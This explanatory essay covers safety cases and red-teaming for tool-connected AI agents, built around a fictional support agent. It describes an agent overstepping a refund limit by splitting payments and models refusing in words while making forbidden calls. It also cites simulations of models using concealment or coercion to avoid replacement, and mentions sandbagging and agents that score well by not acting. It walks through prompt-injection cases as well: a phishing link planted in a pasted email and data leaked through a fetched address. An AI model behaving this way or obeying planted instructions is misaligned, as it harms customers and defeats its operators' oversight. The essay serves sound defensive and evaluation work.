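# Safety cases and red-teaming before an AI model is connected to external tools

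## What changes when a model is connected to tools

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It can draft a letter, code or an order to a bank, and a person then decides what to do with the draft. Developers now also connect these models to tools, such as a mail client, a database or a code runner. Tools are functions outside the model that other software executes when the model outputs a request for them. A model with tools can send the letter, run the code and place the order.

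Before connecting a model to tools, a developer may want some assurance about what will follow, and a regulator may demand it. One way to provide it is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Some of the evidence can come from red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail in harmful ways. Requiring red-teaming before connection leaves open what the testers should try and what a developer may conclude when they find nothing. The hardest thing to show is that the system cannot acquire a right that nobody gave it.

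An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software around the model that offers it tools, executes its requests and returns the results. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, uses "harness" only for the loop that calls the model and handles its requests, and "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses the two words as synonyms. It also points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness working together. Test results therefore no longer describe the model once it is put into a different harness.

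### The support agent

In this entirely fictional example, an online shop runs an agent that answers 10,000 support tickets a day. The agent can read a ticket, read the order record of the customer who wrote it, issue a refund of up to $50, and send a reply. It is not authorized to read other customers' records or issue larger refunds, so human staff handle cases that need either.

### One tool call, step by step

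Suppose a customer writes that a $38 lamp arrived broken. The model has already retrieved the ticket and the order record with two tool calls, and the next step is a refund.

The harness gives the model a text description of the refund tool in advance. The description contains a name such as `issue_refund`, a sentence on what the tool does, and a schema, which is a formal list of the tool's arguments (here an order number and an amount). Bolin (2026), who works on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, explains how Codex does this in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness sends the tool descriptions with the developer's instructions and the user's message, and all of this text becomes one sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments of text on which a model operates. Labels give some parts of the sequence more weight than others, with the developer's text ranking above the user's.

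The model uses that sequence to generate either a final message or a tool request. For the lamp, it generates a request to call `issue_refund` for order 4471 with an amount of 38.00. No money has moved yet. Anthropic's developer documentation, *How tool use works*, states that the model "never runs anything on its own."

The harness runs the tool. It reads the tool's name and arguments, contacts the shop's payment service and presents a credential, which is a password, key or token that the service accepts as proof of permission to act. The service checks the credential and the amount, then pays. The check is the same whether a clerk, a script or a language model wrote the request. According to Anthropic, the model receives only the tool's schema and result, never the code behind it. The credential therefore stays out of the model's text unless a developer puts it there or a tool's output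 contains it.

The $50 limit could be set in several places, including the model's instructions and the payment service. An instruction only makes a request for $80 less likely, while a rule in the payment service blocks such a request whatever the model generated. In the fictional shop, the payment service applies the rule to each refund.

Last, the harness appends the result, say "refunded $38.00", to the model's context (the text from which it generates its next output) and runs the model again. This step lets a text generator pursue a task, because each request can depend on the result of the one before. Here, the next request is a reply telling the customer that the money is on its way. If the payment service had returned an error, the next request would have been different. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool request. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds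 of calls in a single turn.

A model's context has a fixed size, so when the text in it grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, a survey of agent security, warn that cutting old text can remove safety instructions at the beginning, and that a summary can lose a subtle constraint. If the shop let its agent work through a whole morning's tickets in one context, the refund instructions might be missing from it by the end, although the rule in the payment service would still apply.

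Some tool calls don't pass through the developer's own software. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and one request from the developer can trigger several searches before any response comes back. The developer usually learns about these calls only after they finish.

An agent's report may also differ from what it has done. In an example from Anthropic's testing guide, a flight-booking agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The shop likewise has to check its payment ledger rather than rely on the reply to the customer.

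### Connectors and sandboxes

Connector standards spare developers most of the work of writing separate code for every service an agent uses. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) dates to November 2024. Its maintainers compare it to a USB-C port, one plug for many devices. A program called a server wraps a service such as a mail system or database and publishes a list of its tools. The harness fetches the list, passes it to the model, and sends the model's requests back to the server in a standard form. The maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month across MCP's main software kits when they announced its July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

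The Model Context Protocol standardizes how requests travel but leaves much of the safety to the people at either end of the connection. A server must validate inputs and implement access controls, and it may offer different tools depending on the credential sent with the request. The protocol recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call. It also allows the list of tools to change over time, so an agent that had four tools when the testers finished could have five a week later without anyone at the shop having changed anything. The July 2026 version tightened the handling of credentials. Client software must now check which authorization server issued a login response before using it, and may not reuse client credentials from one authorization server with another.

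Developers often respond to worries about agents by using a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to limit what code or an agent can reach. But a sandbox may not cover all of an agent's tools. Bolin explains that in Codex, the sandbox applies only to the built-in tool for running shell commands, and tools provided through MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. A sandbox would also do little to limit the support agent, whose refund tool is meant to reach the outside world.

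### Instructions in the wrong place

The model receives the shop's instructions, the tool descriptions, the tickets and the tool results as one sequence of text. Labels mark the source of each part, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees that the model won't treat a ticket as instructions to follow. Attackers exploit this by planting instructions in content that an agent will read, a method called indirect prompt injection. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with showing in 2023 that the method could compromise real applications. The paper argues that the problem goes beyond any single exploit, because many AI systems do not reliably distinguish data from instructions.

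If that diagnosis is right, filtering out known attack phrases does not fix the underlying problem. The shop is particularly exposed because its agent spends nearly all its time reading text written by strangers. Connectors increase that exposure slightly, since Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers can attach notes on how their tools behave. The protocol requires client software to treat those notes as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

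### Three sources of harm

A customer may misuse the agent. For example, he might falsely claim that a $45 jacket never arrived, then make the same claim from three other accounts. A customer with more technical skill might try a jailbreak, a prompt worded to exploit gaps in the model's safety training, to get the agent to ignore its instructions entirely.

An attacker can plant instructions in content that an honest customer submits. For example, a customer might receive an odd delivery notice by email and paste it into a ticket to ask whether it is genuine. Near the bottom, the attacker has written that support systems must include a certain link in their answer so that the customer can confirm her card details. If the model follows that instruction, the agent sends the attacker's link to the customer under the shop's name.

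The agent can also overstep its authority without an adversary. For example, a customer's $80 coffee grinder arrives cracked. She is owed a refund, but human staff should handle the case. The agent requests an $80 refund anyway, the payment service rejects it, and the error message enters the agent's context. The agent then issues two $40 refunds.

The elements of that last case are ordinary. Under the Model Context Protocol's rules, developers should pass tool errors back to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. This is sensible when the error is a mistyped date, but an agent that is good at getting round such errors may also be good at getting round a spending limit. Anthropic's engineers saw a harmless example of similar behaviour in Claude Opus 4.5. On a test problem about booking a flight, the model found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written,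 though Anthropic judged its solution better for the user. Kasneci and Kasneci cite more worrying simulations, in which leading models under pressure resorted to concealment or coercion to preserve their goals or avoid replacement, but caution that these do not establish how often deployed systems behave this way.

In the shop, the agent was allowed to make each of the offending calls. The $45 refund and each of the two $40 refunds are within the limit, and sending replies is part of the agent's job. A check that looks at one call at a time passes all of them, because an agent's permissions (what the rules grant it directly) are narrower than its authority (everything it can bring about with those permissions).

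The sources of harm still need separate treatment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues, about far larger dangers, that human misuse and autonomous failure need not share causes or call for the same safeguards. The same is true of refunds. Software that spots repeated claims for lost parcels would catch the man with the jacket but do nothing about the link. A filter on incoming text might stop the link, but it would have nothing to flag in the case of the coffee grinder, where the incoming text was an honest complaint.

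### Before and after the call

As long as a model only produces text, a person can review it and delete a bad draft before acting on it. Once the harness executes requests as they come, an error has already taken effect by the time anyone reads about it. Kasneci and Kasneci describe how a small misreading can then modify data, alter permissions or start an irreversible process. Some of the support agent's mistakes are easier to reverse than others. The shop may be able to recover a refund, but it cannot take back a reply once the customer has typed her card number into the fraudster's page.

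The obvious remedy, having a person review each request before it is executed, would require the staff that the shop bought the agent to avoid employing. At 10,000 tickets a day, one minute of reading per ticket comes to 167 hours, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Kasneci and Kasneci propose a graduated scheme: low-risk actions run automatically, medium-risk actions wait for a person to confirm them, and high-risk actions need independent verification. They also warn that human review can become nominal when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. Most shops would probably adopt a scheme like this. But somebody has to sort the actions by risk beforehand, and a shop that worries mainly about money would surely have classed "send a reply" as low-risk.

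Without a reviewer, the shop depends on staff noticing faults quickly. Ten thousand tickets spread evenly over 24 hours is about 417 an hour. A fault discovered after one hour could have affected all of those tickets, and one full refund on each would total nearly $21,000.

Before the model is connected, the same fault is very easy to fix. The developer can remove a tool, lower the limit or choose another model, and no customer ever learns of the fault. The developer gets this opportunity again whenever the agent is given a new tool or a broader credential, or an MCP server changes its tool list, because each change makes a new connection, even if nobody at the company thinks of it as one. The drawback of testing this early is that the developer can learn about the agent only by trying it against stand-ins for the real payment service and customers.

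## Tool-enabled behaviour and why chat tests do not cover it

A tester at the shop can type the complaint about the $80 coffee grinder into a chat window with no tools attached. The model may well answer, correctly, that a refund of this size needs a member of staff. This is weak evidence about the agent, because the shop has reason to fear that the agent will pay $40 twice, which it cannot do without tools.

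Tool-enabled behaviour is conduct that becomes impossible when a model's tools are removed and nothing else changes. Without tools, the model can still write "I have refunded you", but it can no longer move the $38. The behaviour may span several calls, as the two refunds for the grinder do. It may also include a call that the agent leaves out, such as the reply that should have followed a refund.

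### Capability, propensity and opportunity

A capability is what a model can do, a propensity is what it tends to do, and an opportunity is what its surroundings allow. The double refund requires all three. The model must be able to work out that two payments of $40 make $80, it must tend to look for such a workaround after a rejection, and the payment service must accept another refund on the same order. A chat test can establish the capability, since the tester can ask how to pay $80 under a $50 limit. It gives a rough idea of the propensity but cannot reveal the opportunity, which depends on the payment service's configuration.

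*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues for measuring propensities separately from capabilities. For example, a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion, and a tester learns nothing about its skill from that failure. Such measurement is still immature. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release.

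Many writers call opportunities "affordances", but they define the term differently. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines affordances as resources and opportunities in the environment through which a system can affect the world. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) counts an agent's components and design as affordances, but lists executing code and altering permissions as capabilities. The difference matters when a developer claims that an agent "cannot" read other customers' records. If the model lacks the skill, the next version may have it, whereas if the agent only lacks a tool, the claim holds until someone adds one or the agent finds another way in. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) warns that arguments from missing affordances become harder to make as systems grow more autonomous, because a highly autonomous system could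 gain affordances that nobody meant to give it.

### Why the whole configuration needs assessing

Behaviour depends on both the model and its surroundings, so a safety assessment should cover a specific configuration: the combination of model version, harness, instructions, tools, credentials and environment. Assessing every new configuration takes a lot of work, and a team that rewrites its instructions every week would like to assume that small changes don't affect the agent's safety.

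*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found that the wording of a model's instructions can change how often it avoids forbidden tool calls. The study tested six leading models on the same scenarios, most of them attempts to obtain protected data, and varied only the closing lines of the instructions. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden tool calls in 73% of the attempts when told to check that each action was authorized, but in 16% when urged to use its tools freely. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate varied less, from 95% to 74%.

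European policy partly provides for assessing configurations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, covers models but not the systems that others build on them. Its signatories still accept that they should consider the surrounding software as far as they can foresee it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code calls for developers to examine propensities and affordances as well as capabilities.

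The boundary of the configuration is not always obvious. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a script to delete a former employer's backups, and then runs the script themselves. The damage is the same as if an agent had run it, but the behaviour is not tool-enabled because the model only wrote text. A chat test covers this case well, since the tester can ask for the script and read the answer.

Use is harder to classify when the user has stopped making decisions. An office worker who pastes every suggested command into a terminal, then pastes the error messages back into the chat, is doing manually what a harness does automatically. Strictly, the definition still excludes this because no software executes the model's requests, but a developer who knows that people use the product this way should test it as though it were connected to tools.

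A "read-only" web tool can still disclose data. To fetch a page, the tool sends an address to a server, and whoever runs that server can log the address. Suppose the shop lets its agent open couriers' tracking pages. An instruction planted in a ticket could direct the agent to a page on the attacker's server, at an address ending in the customer's name and street. The attacker would get the data from the request even if the page were blank. To catch this tool-enabled behaviour, a tester has to record the addresses the agent requests as well as the answers it writes.

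### How far safety in conversation carries over

Much safety training teaches models to give written refusals to harmful requests. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still refuse when the same request comes in an agent's format. They had another model rewrite each of 400 harmful requests into a harmless version with the same setting and tools. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, refused 58% of the harmful requests as a chatbot. It refused 3% when a role description, instructions for calling tools and the tool specifications were added.

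To find the cause, the researchers examined the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. They subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get a "refusal direction". A new request's position along that direction is its refusal score. In the chatbot format, a harmful request outscored a harmless one 92.7% of the time. The role description barely changed this, the calling instructions lowered it to 89.1%, and the tool specifications lowered it to 74.0%. Two other small models also had their largest drop when the tool specifications were added.

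The format of the specifications did more harm than their content. Rewriting them as plain text brought Llama's figure back up to 88.5%, while keeping the schema but replacing its words with nonsense left it at 77.6%. Pan and colleagues then corrected for the schema's effect in the activations, without changing the input. Refusals rose from 5% to 47.5%, which suggests that the format is a cause. Doubling the strength of the correction mostly produced unusable output.

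Harnesses commonly present tools as schemas, so this would be a serious problem if it held for large models. The fall from 58% to 3% comes from a single model with 8 billion parameters, and the evidence for larger models is mixed. Pan and colleagues built a safeguard called SafeKeep, in which the model judges a request alongside plain-text specifications before the normal agent takes over. Across four models, SafeKeep raised average refusals of harmful tasks from 23.8% to 70.6%. A version that kept the schemas in the judging step averaged 45.0%. On GPT5.4-mini, however, the version with schemas refused more of the harmful tasks (66.4% against 57.4%), although it handled fewer tasks correctly overall.

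A related weakness of larger models is that they can refuse in words and still make the forbidden call. In one example from Cartagena and Teixeira, a model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols while requesting the protected clinical data and exporting a document. They counted 219 such cases across all six models, even under instructions that warned against this. Under instructions that encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 written refusals came with a forbidden call. A tester who read only the final messages would have marked all 211 as safe. The tools in this study were mock-ups that returned whatever the model asked for, so the results show what the models attempted, not what a real hospital's database would have allowed.

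Relying on several safeguards at once is risky if each is relaxed on the assumption that another will hold. In one recorded run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated reasoning that correctly identified a jailbreak, then requested four production secrets on the ground that the tools had their own access controls. Those controls existed in that run and blocked the requests. At the shop, an engineer might have left such a control out because the model refused so reliably in chat.

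Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, looked at the decision to call a tool in the first place. They gave seven open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant web page and a tool to fetch it. Written refusals accompanied 33.6% of the calls that the models made. The researchers also scored the answers that models gave without calling the tool, so that the total harm was

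P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm | call) + P(no call) × P(harm | no call).

Mistral-7B shows why a test should count harmful answers both with and without a tool call. The model called the tool for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, but all of those calls led to harmful answers. It answered the rest from memory, and 64.5% of those answers were also harmful. In total, about 67% of the requests led to harmful answers, but a test that counted only harm after a tool call would have reported 7.8%.

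Nawal and colleagues also found that training models on written refusals, with no tool calls in the training data, can reduce harmful tool calls. In three models, harmful calls fell by between 19.6 and 61.5 percentage points, and the models still used the tool for nearly all harmless requests. In the other four, the training damaged ordinary tool use, and two of them stopped calling the tool for harmless requests altogether. This is a pilot result, with one training run per model. It shows that safety in conversation can carry over to tool use, but developers can't use it to predict when that will happen.

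The study counted harm only in the written answers, so a call to the read-only tool that leaked data through the requested address would have been scored as harmless. This matters because the models could write addresses themselves. When the researchers supplied no address, six of the seven models made one up and called the tool, on between 16.2% and 58.1% of the harmful requests.

### Safety that comes from doing nothing

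If a test counts only forbidden calls, an agent that never acts gets a perfect score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best in Cartagena and Teixeira's comparison under neutral instructions, making no forbidden call in 80% of its attempts, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. But it made no tool call at all in 74% of its attempts. Among attempts with at least one call, the share without a forbidden call ranged from 11% to 24% across all six models.

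*AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that separates caution from judgement. It uses families of four tasks that share the same tools and workflow. One task is openly harmful, one disguises the same harm as routine work, one is plainly harmless, and one is harmless but sounds alarming. At the shop, the alarming task might be a ticket about fraud and stolen cards from a customer who is owed a refund. The disguised task might be a polite request for a refund on an order that the shop has already refunded. Whether a refund is owed depends on the order record, which the agent sees only after it has started work, so a chat test with one message and one answer leaves it out.

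Human annotators checked 2,787 families, and the researchers ran 17 configurations on a suite of 1,000. These are some of the results:

| Configuration | Alarming but authorized tasks completed | Disguised harmful tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness | 28.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.5 in the OpenClaw harness | 36.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
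| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

A shop that chose on safety scores alone might pick GPT-5.5 and leave many of its distressed customers waiting. Kimi K3 was just as safe on the disguised tasks and completed twice as many of the authorized ones, so the trade-off between safety and usefulness is not fixed. The two harnesses differ by 8.5 points with the same model, which is another reason to assess the configuration and not only the model.

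These percentages are less precise than they look. A language model simulated the tools, and automatic judges scored the results from 0 to 3, with 2 as the pass mark. Human scores were within one point of the judges' in 91.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 96.7% of risk comparisons, but one point can separate a pass from a failure. About half of the 1,000 families concern cybercrime, so the failure rates would not transfer directly to handling customer complaints about lamps.

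### Finding hazards before testing

The shop still has to decide what to test for. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers in aviation and other high-risk fields use to look for accidents that arise when parts interact, even if each part works as intended.

One example is a calendar agent that can list events, change an event and send email. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and discloses the appointment, even though no attacker was involved and every tool worked correctly.

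The analyst first identifies the people affected, here the user and the other attendees, and lists what each of them values and could lose. The user could lose privacy, and the attendees could learn of the change too late. Next, the analyst asks what the agent might do to cause each loss, decides which losses are worth preventing, and writes requirements. Doshi and colleagues arrive at two requirements. Notification emails must leave out private information unless the user authorizes it, and the agent must promptly tell all attendees about a change. They then restate these as rules precise enough for software to enforce. For example, one email to each attendee must directly follow every change to an event.

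The same steps, applied to the support agent, might produce this:

| Who is affected | Possible loss | What the agent might do | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone named in an order record | Their home address reaches the wrong person | Copy details from the record into a reply | Replies never state a delivery address |
| A customer owed a refund | The money never comes | Neither pay nor pass the case on | Every unsettled claim reaches staff the same day |
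| A customer who trusts the shop's messages | A fraudster gets their card details | Repeat a link from a ticket | Replies contain only links that the shop has approved |
| The shop | Refunds exceed the limit | Split one refund into several | Refunds on one order total at most $50 without staff approval |

Some of this is useful before testing. None of the agent's four tools passes a case to staff, so the shop has to arrange the handover another way. To meet the last requirement, the payment service would have to add up the refunds on each order.

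The agent can disclose the address in the top row through two calls that are each harmless on their own. Suppose a woman has left her husband and uses the account they still share to order a lamp for her new flat. He notices the charge and writes to ask where the lamp is. The agent reads the order record, which it is allowed to do for any customer who writes in, and replies that the courier delivered the lamp on Tuesday, giving the address. Reading the record did not send the address outside the shop, and the agent could not have included the address in its reply without reading the record.

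*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) calls this pattern joint emergence, in which two functions together produce a third that neither produces alone. The paper also explains how a diagram can hide it. If an analyst draws an arrow from one function to another only when the first is enough to obtain the second, no arrow leads to "disclose address" from either "read order record" or "send reply", so the agent looks safe. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) points out that reviewing permissions tool by tool has the same weakness.

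Attackers can also produce such combinations on purpose. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on the code-hosting site GitHub in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish their contents. Cartagena and Teixeira cite experiments by Li and colleagues in which attacks built from individually harmless calls succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Hazard analysis can miss a great deal. An analyst who considered only the people who write to the shop would have overlooked the woman in the new flat, who did not write the ticket. An analyst who accepts the label "read-only" on a page-fetching tool will not look for data leaving through it. There can also be too many combinations of calls to check by hand. Four tools allow 16 ordered pairs of calls, which an analyst could go through in an afternoon, but 1,024 sequences of five, even ignoring what each call contains. Doshi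 and colleagues used software to check a formal model of their calendar agent exhaustively, but only for the tools in the model and sequences up to a fixed length.

Doshi and colleagues limit the method to agents with a narrow task, because it is difficult to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one. Even for a narrow agent, the analysis can only establish that something could happen, such as the support agent splitting a refund. The shop has to run the agent to learn how often it does.

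## What a safety case is and what it must show

Once the shop has run its agent in a test environment, it will have a list of requirements and a folder of test results. Someone must then decide whether those results justify connecting the agent to real customers and real money. A safety case sets out the reasoning for that decision, and it is valid only for the use and setting it describes. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) add that a system is presumed unsafe until its developer convincingly argues otherwise. So if the shop has never tested for leaked addresses, it cannot count the absence of known leaks as evidence that the agent is safe.

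### The parts of the argument

A claim is a statement about the system that is true or false, such as "refunds on one order total at most $50 without staff approval". Evidence can be a test result, a log, a mathematical proof or an expert's opinion, and an argument explains why that evidence supports the claim. A safety case also includes the context in which the claim applies and the assumptions made without proof. A defeater is a reason that, if true, would make a claim false or leave it unsupported.

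Broad claims are hard to test directly. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) mainly uses two methods to make them specific. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. For example, "the agent handles money safely" might become "it never overpays" and "it pays every refund that is owed". This works only if the parts cover the whole claim, and here they don't, because the agent could also pay the right amount to the wrong person. Substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to test. "The agent does not pass on fraudsters' links" might become "the agent passed on no such links in 2,000 test tickets". This helps only if the test tickets resemble real ones. The template includes each of these conditions in the diagram as a side-claim, where a reviewer can challenge it.

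There are two common notations for such diagrams. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has the three elements in its name. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has six: goals, strategies, solutions, context, assumptions and justifications. Goemans and colleagues chose CAE because newcomers find it easier to read. GSN is well established in high-risk industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case written in it. A fragment of the shop's case looks much the same in either:

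| CAE | GSN | Support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal | Refunds on one order total at most $50 without staff approval |
| Argument | Strategy | The agent can pay only through the payment service, which adds up all refunds on an order before paying |
| Evidence | Solution | Testers requested 500 refunds that would have taken an order past $50, and the service rejected all 500 |

The middle line is easy to leave out, but without it the reader has no reason to think that a test of the payment service is relevant to a claim about the agent. The context here would be the current version of the payment service and the credential the agent uses. One assumption is that the agent has no other way to give money away, such as issuing vouchers.

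A possible defeater is that two $40 requests for the same order arrive at the same instant. The service might check both against a total of zero and pay both. If the testers sent their 500 requests one at a time, they would not have seen this. The shop could make the service lock an order while it processes a refund, and then test the lock.

### What a safety case is not

Much of what developers already produce can serve as evidence in a safety case, but is not a safety case by itself. For example, GPT-5.2 scored 73% on a benchmark for avoiding forbidden tool calls under one set of instructions. Whether 73% is good enough depends on how much harm a forbidden call would do and what else might stop it, which the score doesn't measure.

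A system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests, known risks and safeguards, contains far more evidence. But readers may have to work out which result bears on which risk, and whether the results still apply in their own harness. A risk register, which safety engineers often call a hazard log, tracks what could go wrong and what people are doing about it. The shop's table of possible losses could be the start of one. But the shop could mark every entry "resolved" and still have no argument that the list was complete or that the fixes worked.

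Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must address the outcome, whereas a compliance checklist records the steps a developer took, such as testing the agent before release. They apply the same distinction to a company's safety framework, its general policy on dangerous capabilities. A safety case must explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable, as well as show that the company followed it.

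### From nuclear power to paperwork

Safety cases began formally in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, safety assurance had traditionally meant following detailed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that these rules did not push developers to assess the safety of a whole system. A safety case makes the developer or operator responsible for that assessment. In nuclear power and at petrochemical installations, a regulator must approve the safety case before granting a licence.

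A safety case can become a formality that people write to confirm a decision they have already made. Engineers call such cases "paper safety". *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) cites the safety researcher Leveson, who warned that authors often leave out important threats and that evaluators may not notice. It also cites Haddon-Cave, who raised a similar concern in his analysis of the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod. He proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which would direct attention to how a system might fail.

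Clymer and colleagues recommend having both a safety case and a risk case. A separate team of experts would write the risk case, and evaluators would hear both sides as if the system were on trial. Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that authorities including Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea. An opposing team might still help with AI, where evaluators have less experience of what can go wrong.

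Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Most practitioners consider them effective, but these practitioners may be biased because they write safety cases for a living.

### The move to frontier AI

Interest in safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, grew quickly in 2024. In March, Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four types:

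- **Inability:** the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
- **Control:** the system might be able to cause the harm, but existing safeguards prevent it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** a credible AI adviser judges the system safe.

They expected developers to move down this list as AI systems became more powerful. The shop already has to skip the first type. To argue that its agent is unable to pay $80 in two parts, it would have to show that the model cannot add 40 and 40, or cannot use the refund tool it needs for its job. The shop could instead make a control argument based on the payment service. It could add a trustworthiness argument if tests showed that the agent doesn't look for a way round a rejected refund.

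In October, Buhl and colleagues argued for adopting safety cases, saying that writing the reasoning down exposes gaps in it and shows which conclusions are in doubt when a safeguard stops working. For regulators, the main attraction is flexibility. Nobody yet knows which fixed rules would keep frontier AI safe, and developers know more about their systems than officials do, so it makes sense for developers to propose and justify the methods. The drawback is that regulators have to exercise judgement. They might approve an inadequate case, and outsiders may struggle to check a long technical document that is partly secret.

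The early papers also differ on what "acceptably safe" means. Clymer and colleagues give a 0.1% probability of catastrophe during a deployment as an example of a threshold. Buhl and colleagues, in their sketch of a safety case, use a probability of one in ten million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. For a one-year deployment, the second threshold is 10,000 times stricter, so a developer could meet the first and miss the second by a wide margin. Both figures are illustrations, not recommendations. Goemans and colleagues set no numerical threshold because, they argue, nobody can yet evaluate one reliably and a precise figure would suggest rigour that does not exist.

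### How an inability argument works

Goemans and colleagues published a safety case template in November 2024. It shows how a developer might argue that a model is too weak at hacking to create an unacceptable risk.

1. **Identify the threats.** The developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target. In the main example, a technically literate non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer must cover at least the easiest attacks, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
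2. **Choose safe substitutes.** Nobody should test a model on a real power station, so the developer picks proxy tasks, such as "capture the flag" exercises in which the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a computer system.
3. **Set a threshold.** With the model's help, the non-expert must not perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. To know what score that is, researchers have to measure how people at each level do without the model.
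4. **Run the tests.** People may attempt the tasks with the model's help, or the model may attempt them itself as an agent.
5. **Rule out hidden ability.** The developer must show that a low score reflects the model's limits and not a poor test. Evaluators therefore try better prompts, add tools and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task.

The core argument is that a dangerous model would pass the tests, and this model fails them, so it is not dangerous. The first premise is the difficult one because it depends on having the right threats, representative tasks, a sensible threshold and thorough testing. If each of these four conditions independently had a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all four held would be 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Goemans and colleagues treat claims as true or false, but they suggest that future work could attach probabilities to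 them.

Testers may also face sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered this very unlikely in the models of the time. Fine-tuning on successful examples offers some protection, but it can fail if the examples are poor or if the model would have solved the task differently.

Clymer and colleagues rate the argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability as strong for weak systems and poor for powerful ones. Even many failed attempts can't quite prove that a model lacks an ability, because a single later success would show that it has it. This matters less when the model is far from dangerous, as GPT-2 was in 2019, since better prompts or software are then unlikely to make a difference. When a model is closer to the danger threshold, a modest improvement in the harness could make it dangerous after the developer has finished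 testing.

Eventually the conclusion of an inability argument becomes false. Clymer and colleagues expect that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, would also have some of the dangerous capabilities. Better testing cannot fix the argument at that point, and the developer has to rely on safeguards or on the model's behaviour.

### The dispute over established practice

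Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that the frontier AI literature uses the term "safety case" but leaves out much of the practice. In established industries, engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. Frontier AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release. An aircraft is safe to fly because of the decisions its engineers made throughout development, and successful test flights are only part of the evidence. For a language model, the equivalent decisions would include what to leave out of the training data and which training methods to avoid.

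They also want a systematic risk assessment to support the argument. Developers would identify hazards, remove those they can, and reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest. Someone responsible for the system would then decide whether to accept the remaining risk, and the safety case would record why.

The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues includes the claim that a model poses no unacceptable risk of new kinds of cyberattack. They support this claim with evidence of monitoring, a procedure for revising the case and an emergency plan. Feakins and colleagues object that no argument connects the evidence to the claim. They are right, because the evidence shows at most that the developer would notice a new attack and respond to it. Goemans and colleagues themselves list two defeaters: the harm might come faster than the response, and the developer would have strong incentives not to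 withdraw its product.

Feakins and colleagues also question the reason for adopting safety cases at all. Clymer, Buhl and their colleagues appeal to the use of safety cases in other industries, but frontier developers can't rely on that record if they drop the methods those industries use. This seems right, although the record itself rests largely on practitioners' opinions.

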